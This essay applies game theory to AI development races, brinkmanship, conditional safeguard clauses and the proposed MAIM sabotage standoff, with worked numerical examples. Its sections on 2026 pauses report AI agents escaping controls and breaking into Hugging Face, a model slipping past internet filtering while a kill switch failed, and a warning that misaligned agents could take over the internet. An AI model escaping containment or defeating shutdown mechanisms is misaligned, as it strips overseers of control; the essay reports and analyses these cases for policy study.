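Secrecy is most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. When the danger is greater, a firm that could secretly build a lead would choose not to, because its own system might ruin the firm.

Quicker detection doesn't always help. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks there is only about one chance in twelve that the other would ever stop. If one unit of time in the model is a year, disaster would arrive after about a year of racing on average. When news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can both stop on an agreed date. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster strikes. When it takes less than seven months, a firm is willing to stop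 first, because a rival that is prepared to stop will soon see this and stop too.

Agreements fail in the middle range because faster news makes cheating less risky. A firm can keep racing past the agreed date until it confirms that the other has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement that worked when the firms knew less about each other.

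### Danger from haste and danger that remains

A quick war ends the danger sooner in Schram's model, but a sprint to AGI doesn't cut short a danger that comes from the finished system. Even if all the firms stop together, that danger may remain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms are at risk for as long as their technology is ahead of safety research, even after they stop developing it. If safety research needs two years to catch up and the hazard is 6 per cent a year, two firms that stop today still face an 11 per cent chance of disaster.

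Waiting may then seem pointless to the firms. With the profit and discount rates used for the table above, two firms level in the race would pause only if safety research could catch up within about eleven months. Otherwise they would keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth while still running most of the risk. An agreement that both firms would welcome today may therefore appeal to neither after another year of racing.

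At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that leaves behind a permanent hazard, which further development makes worse. A firm compares the profit from continuing only with the *increase* in the hazard, since stopping wouldn't remove the existing hazard. Suppose that another year of development would add 0.3 percentage points to the annual hazard, and that the firm discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. If the existing hazard is 1 per cent, the firm continues as long as the extra year would raise profits by more than 0.3/(5 + 1), or 5 per cent. If the existing hazard is 10 per cent, it continues for any gain above 0.3/(5 + 10), or 2 per cent.

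A firm that already faces great danger has less of a future to protect, so it takes more risks. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, a higher hazard rate makes players quit sooner, because quitting gets them to safety.

### The racer who doubts the danger

The models usually assume that both sides know the chance of disaster and agree on it, but AI developers don't. A racer who thinks the danger is small may act like one who is willing to accept a large danger, and a rival may find it hard to tell the two apart.

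In a nuclear crisis, a player who thinks the danger is lower than the rival believes would behave almost identically to a player with more resolve. A player whose critical risk is 10 per cent, but who thinks the danger is a fifth of what the rival believes, will stand firm until the rival puts the risk at 50 per cent. So would a player who accepted the rival's estimate but had a critical risk of 50 per cent.

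In an AI race, the side that doubts the danger prevails only if its more worried rival has a reason to yield. Suppose that, under mutual pressure, you think two racers would create a 2 per cent risk of disaster, while your rival thinks the risk is 10 per cent. You will race whatever your rival does. If your rival knows this, it holds back, and you win 80 per cent of the time. If it wrongly thinks you are as worried as it is, it may race in the hope that you will yield, and then you both race. As in Powell's crisis game, the danger comes from one side misjudging how far the other will go.

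In the common-flaw race, by contrast, the developer who doubts the danger leads both to race but wins no more often than its rival. If you think the risk is 2 per cent, you will race. Your rival thinks it is 5 per cent and would prefer that you both hold back, but it can't make itself safer by holding back alone, so it races too.

Fear of disaster can make a developer race harder if, as in Tan's saviour premium, it trusts its own system more than its rival's. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, dread of war gives a leader no reason to stand firm longer.

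Evidence also affects doubt and resolve differently. An accident that shows the danger is real may change a doubter's mind, but a resolute player had already accepted that it was real. If evidence convinced both developers under mutual pressure that two racers would create a 10 per cent risk, the former doubter would lose its advantage, and they would be back in an ordinary game of chicken.

The least worried developer is the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Tan links this kind of problem to the "unilateralist's curse", a term that Nick Bostrom and colleagues coined for cases where any one member of a group can act for all. Suppose each racer would create a 4 per cent risk, which is high enough that all would hold back if they knew it. Each developer estimates the risk independently and has a one in ten chance of putting it below the threshold for racing. The chance that at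 least one races by mistake is then 19 per cent with two developers, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

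## Whether AI developers and governments use the danger as pressure

A developer would be practising brinkmanship if it shortened its safety tests to make a rival notice the danger and slow down, and offered to restore them once the rival did. For example, a company might announce that it would train its next model without containment until a competitor halted its largest training run.

Whether a threat works depends as much on the offer to stop as on the danger. Suppose two developers are evenly matched, with the usual stakes (W = 1, L = 1, C = 19). One creates a chance of disaster *d*, which will fall to *q* if the other drops out. The other developer's expected payoff is −19*d* from staying in and −1 − 18*q* from dropping out. If dropping out would end all the danger, that developer should drop out once *d* exceeds 5.3 per cent. If a 5 per cent risk would remain, *d* has to exceed 10 per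 cent. If dropping out would end none of the danger, no threat is big enough to make it worthwhile.

No leading developer is known to have made such an announcement. But in 2025 and 2026 developers issued many warnings and conditional promises, and a few developers slowed down.

### Permission to relax safeguards

Large AI companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all state that they may relax their safeguards if others do, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND.

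OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

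The clause resembles a threat because OpenAI's conduct depends on its rival's. But OpenAI may drop safeguards only if doing so adds no meaningful danger, so the rival has little to fear. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the other developer offers some reassurance. Mostly, though, the clause is an excuse prepared in advance for dropping burdensome safeguards when they no longer seem to achieve much.

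Whether the excuse is a good one depends on the kind of danger. If a rival's model already helps anyone build a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, much as a second racer adds none in the common-flaw race. But if each developer's system could go wrong in its own way, a second careless developer would add almost as much risk as the first, and the clause would not apply.

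The clause also doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as meaningful. If five companies each add half a percentage point to the risk, and each considers its own share negligible, together they add about 2.5 points. If several companies have similar clauses, the least careful one determines how far the others may go, much as the most reckless player sets the risk in Polborn's model.

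In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its own framework required.

A company's statement that it would pause if its competitors did is closer to reassurance than to a threat. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said something like this in January 2026, telling rivals that their companies would reciprocate restraint. Such a statement implies that the company will otherwise keep racing, but it would have done that anyway, so the statement adds no danger.

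Amodei has since made his position less conditional on his competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

### Why OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents escaped their controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments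 and monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capabilities as reasons, and asked nothing of its rivals.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model had found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and a kill switch failed. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any such training run.

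OpenAI resumed after changing how it trains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI stopped because it had lost control of a model, and there is little sign that its rivals responded. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress before the September pause, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but Anthropic did not announce its own delay until 30 November. According to Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make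 up a trained model, from theft. He described the delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular incident.

We can't tell from a short pause how much a company would sacrifice for safety. Suppose an eleven-day pause lowers a developer's chance of winning by half a percentage point. With the usual stakes, this reduces its expected payoff by 0.01, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by just 0.05 percentage points. Even a company that would run a large risk rather than lose the race could choose to pause on those terms.

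### Warnings without a threat

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

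If these fears are justified, AI companies already have the kind of partly uncontrolled danger that Schelling's brinkman needs. But the employees weren't trying to make a rival back down, and some wanted their own employers to stop.

Company leaders have also publicly warned of the danger, and they want rivals to slow down. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development in November. He suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with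 safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

These are warnings, because the speakers describe a danger without promising to increase it if others refuse. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it wants common rules because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. A company that mainly wanted to restrain its competitors might give the same reason, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

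Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top", relies on recruitment rather than fear. When a candidate joins because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those firms become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic has also accepted a small restriction without waiting for others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the period could grow. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share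 price may have many causes, but the rise gives rivals no reason to think the promise was hard to make.

The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is far too small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revises the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver should stop. The waiting periods would add up to only twelve weeks if six more generations of models separate today's systems from the dangerous ones, an assumption he calls optimistic.

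### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Deliberate threats are easier to find in the strategic debate about governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this standoff, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The rivals have reason to act because they would be in danger whether the state controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

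Sabotage of an AI project could escalate to war, which both sides would dread. If the target gives up the project because it expects its equipment to be wrecked, the risk of war is only a by-product of the sabotage. But if it gives up because it fears the attacks might lead to war, and the saboteur is counting on that fear, the sabotage is brinkmanship in the strict sense. The saboteur's demand is clear, and so is its offer to leave the target alone if it complies.

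The running example shows when such a threat is credible. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and would otherwise leave you the loser. Your expected payoff if the project succeeds is −0.9 − 1.9 = −2.8. If sabotage is sure to stop the project and return both sides to 0, you would accept up to a 14.7 per cent risk of war (2.8/19). If you had no fear of an AI disaster, you would accept only 5.3 per cent. The danger that AI creates as a by-product therefore makes a state more willing to risk war deliberately.

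Critics of MAIM, including Oscar Delaney and RAND's Michael Mazarr, object that its red lines are unclear and that it encourages pre-emption. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are training an office assistant or a superintelligence. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a similar point about arms control, noting that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical.

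Unclear evidence matters more when sabotage seems safe. The table uses the same stakes and the assumption that attacking a harmless project gains nothing.

| Risk that sabotage leads to war | How likely the project must be a real bid for dominance before sabotage is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 15% | Never worthwhile |

At a 2 per cent risk of war, a state would attack a project it thought was 80 per cent likely to be harmless. Ellsberg's warning about a low critical risk applies here too. A state that expects sabotage may also hide its project or hurry to finish it, which gives rivals a reason to attack sooner.

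Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The original paper had argued that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, whether or not they adopt it as a policy. It recommended that they build data centres away from cities and clarify the steps by which a conflict might escalate. On this view, talking about red lines makes an existing danger easier to manage.

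This answers the charge that the authors invented the danger, but it doesn't make the standoff stable. An agreed red line would help only if each state could check that the other had not crossed it.

The forms of sabotage least likely to start a war, such as covert attacks, also work poorly as brinkmanship. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that the target may not know who attacked it, and so may not know which country to retaliate against or whose demands to meet. The Soviet submarine's hidden torpedo had a similar weakness in 1962, because it couldn't put pressure on Americans who didn't know it was there.

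James Fearon, in the same collection, questions how much a state would lose if its rival built AGI first. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a single strike or defend perfectly against its weapons. If so, a nuclear-armed state has less reason to risk war to stop a rival's project. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still lead them to attack.

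The US government's recent steps look more like reassurance than a threat of sabotage. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline makes either government less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack, whereas a government practicing brinkmanship might prefer to keep that uncertainty.

American export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, put pressure on China by denying it something it wants. They are not brinkmanship, because the pressure does not come from a shared danger.

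### Whether a faster race is safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals can do or intend. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period before AGI, as long as governments and companies could follow each other's progress through signs such as published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Once built, AGI could help leaders foresee how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions.

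In the next chapter, Brundage treats the speed itself as the danger. He argues that developers know how to make AI systems smarter but not how to understand or control them reliably, and that competition tempts them to cut corners. As evidence, he cites the time companies allow for outside testing, which by 2025 ranged from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better safety procedures explain part of the change, but not all.

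Kreps is mostly worried about a war that starts because one government misreads another, while Brundage is at least as worried about accidents and misuse. If the uncertain period carries a 1 per cent annual risk of war, shortening it from twenty years to ten lowers the total risk from 18.2 to 9.6 per cent. But if the rush also creates a 10 per cent chance that the finished system causes a disaster, the combined risk is 18.6 per cent, slightly more than the original 18.2.

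Kreps's argument also depends on combining speed with openness, and she concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't. A state may have the most to hide when the race is close. Even full openness can increase the danger, as Armstrong and his co-authors found for evenly matched teams whose capabilities are public.

Events since 2025 have supported Brundage more than Kreps. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The escapes at OpenAI were also the kind of control failure Brundage had warned about, although they don't show how much competition was to blame.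 None of this refutes Kreps's view of the risk of war.

### What would show that a risk was chosen

Little or none of the danger that developers are known to have created in 2025 and 2026 looks like risk chosen to put pressure on rivals. Companies report their shorter testing times in the documents released with new models, but they don't tell rivals that the tests will get longer if the rivals slow down. When OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down, they gave up time in the race in order to reduce a danger. MAIM does describe risk chosen as pressure, but as a strategy in which governments, rather than the companies building AI, might make the threat.

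The public record could be misleading, because a company that wanted to frighten its rivals might do so in private. Internal documents would be strong evidence of deliberate pressure if they showed managers leaving out a cheap safeguard so that competitors would notice. It would also be strong evidence if a company relaxed its safeguards when a rival refused to slow down and restored them when the rival agreed. If a developer turned down a free and effective safety measure, its decision would be harder to explain by any other motive.

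The signs that a government was using the danger as pressure would be more familiar from the Cold War. A state practising this kind of brinkmanship would name the project it wanted stopped, let the other side see its preparations to attack, and explain what would make it stand down.
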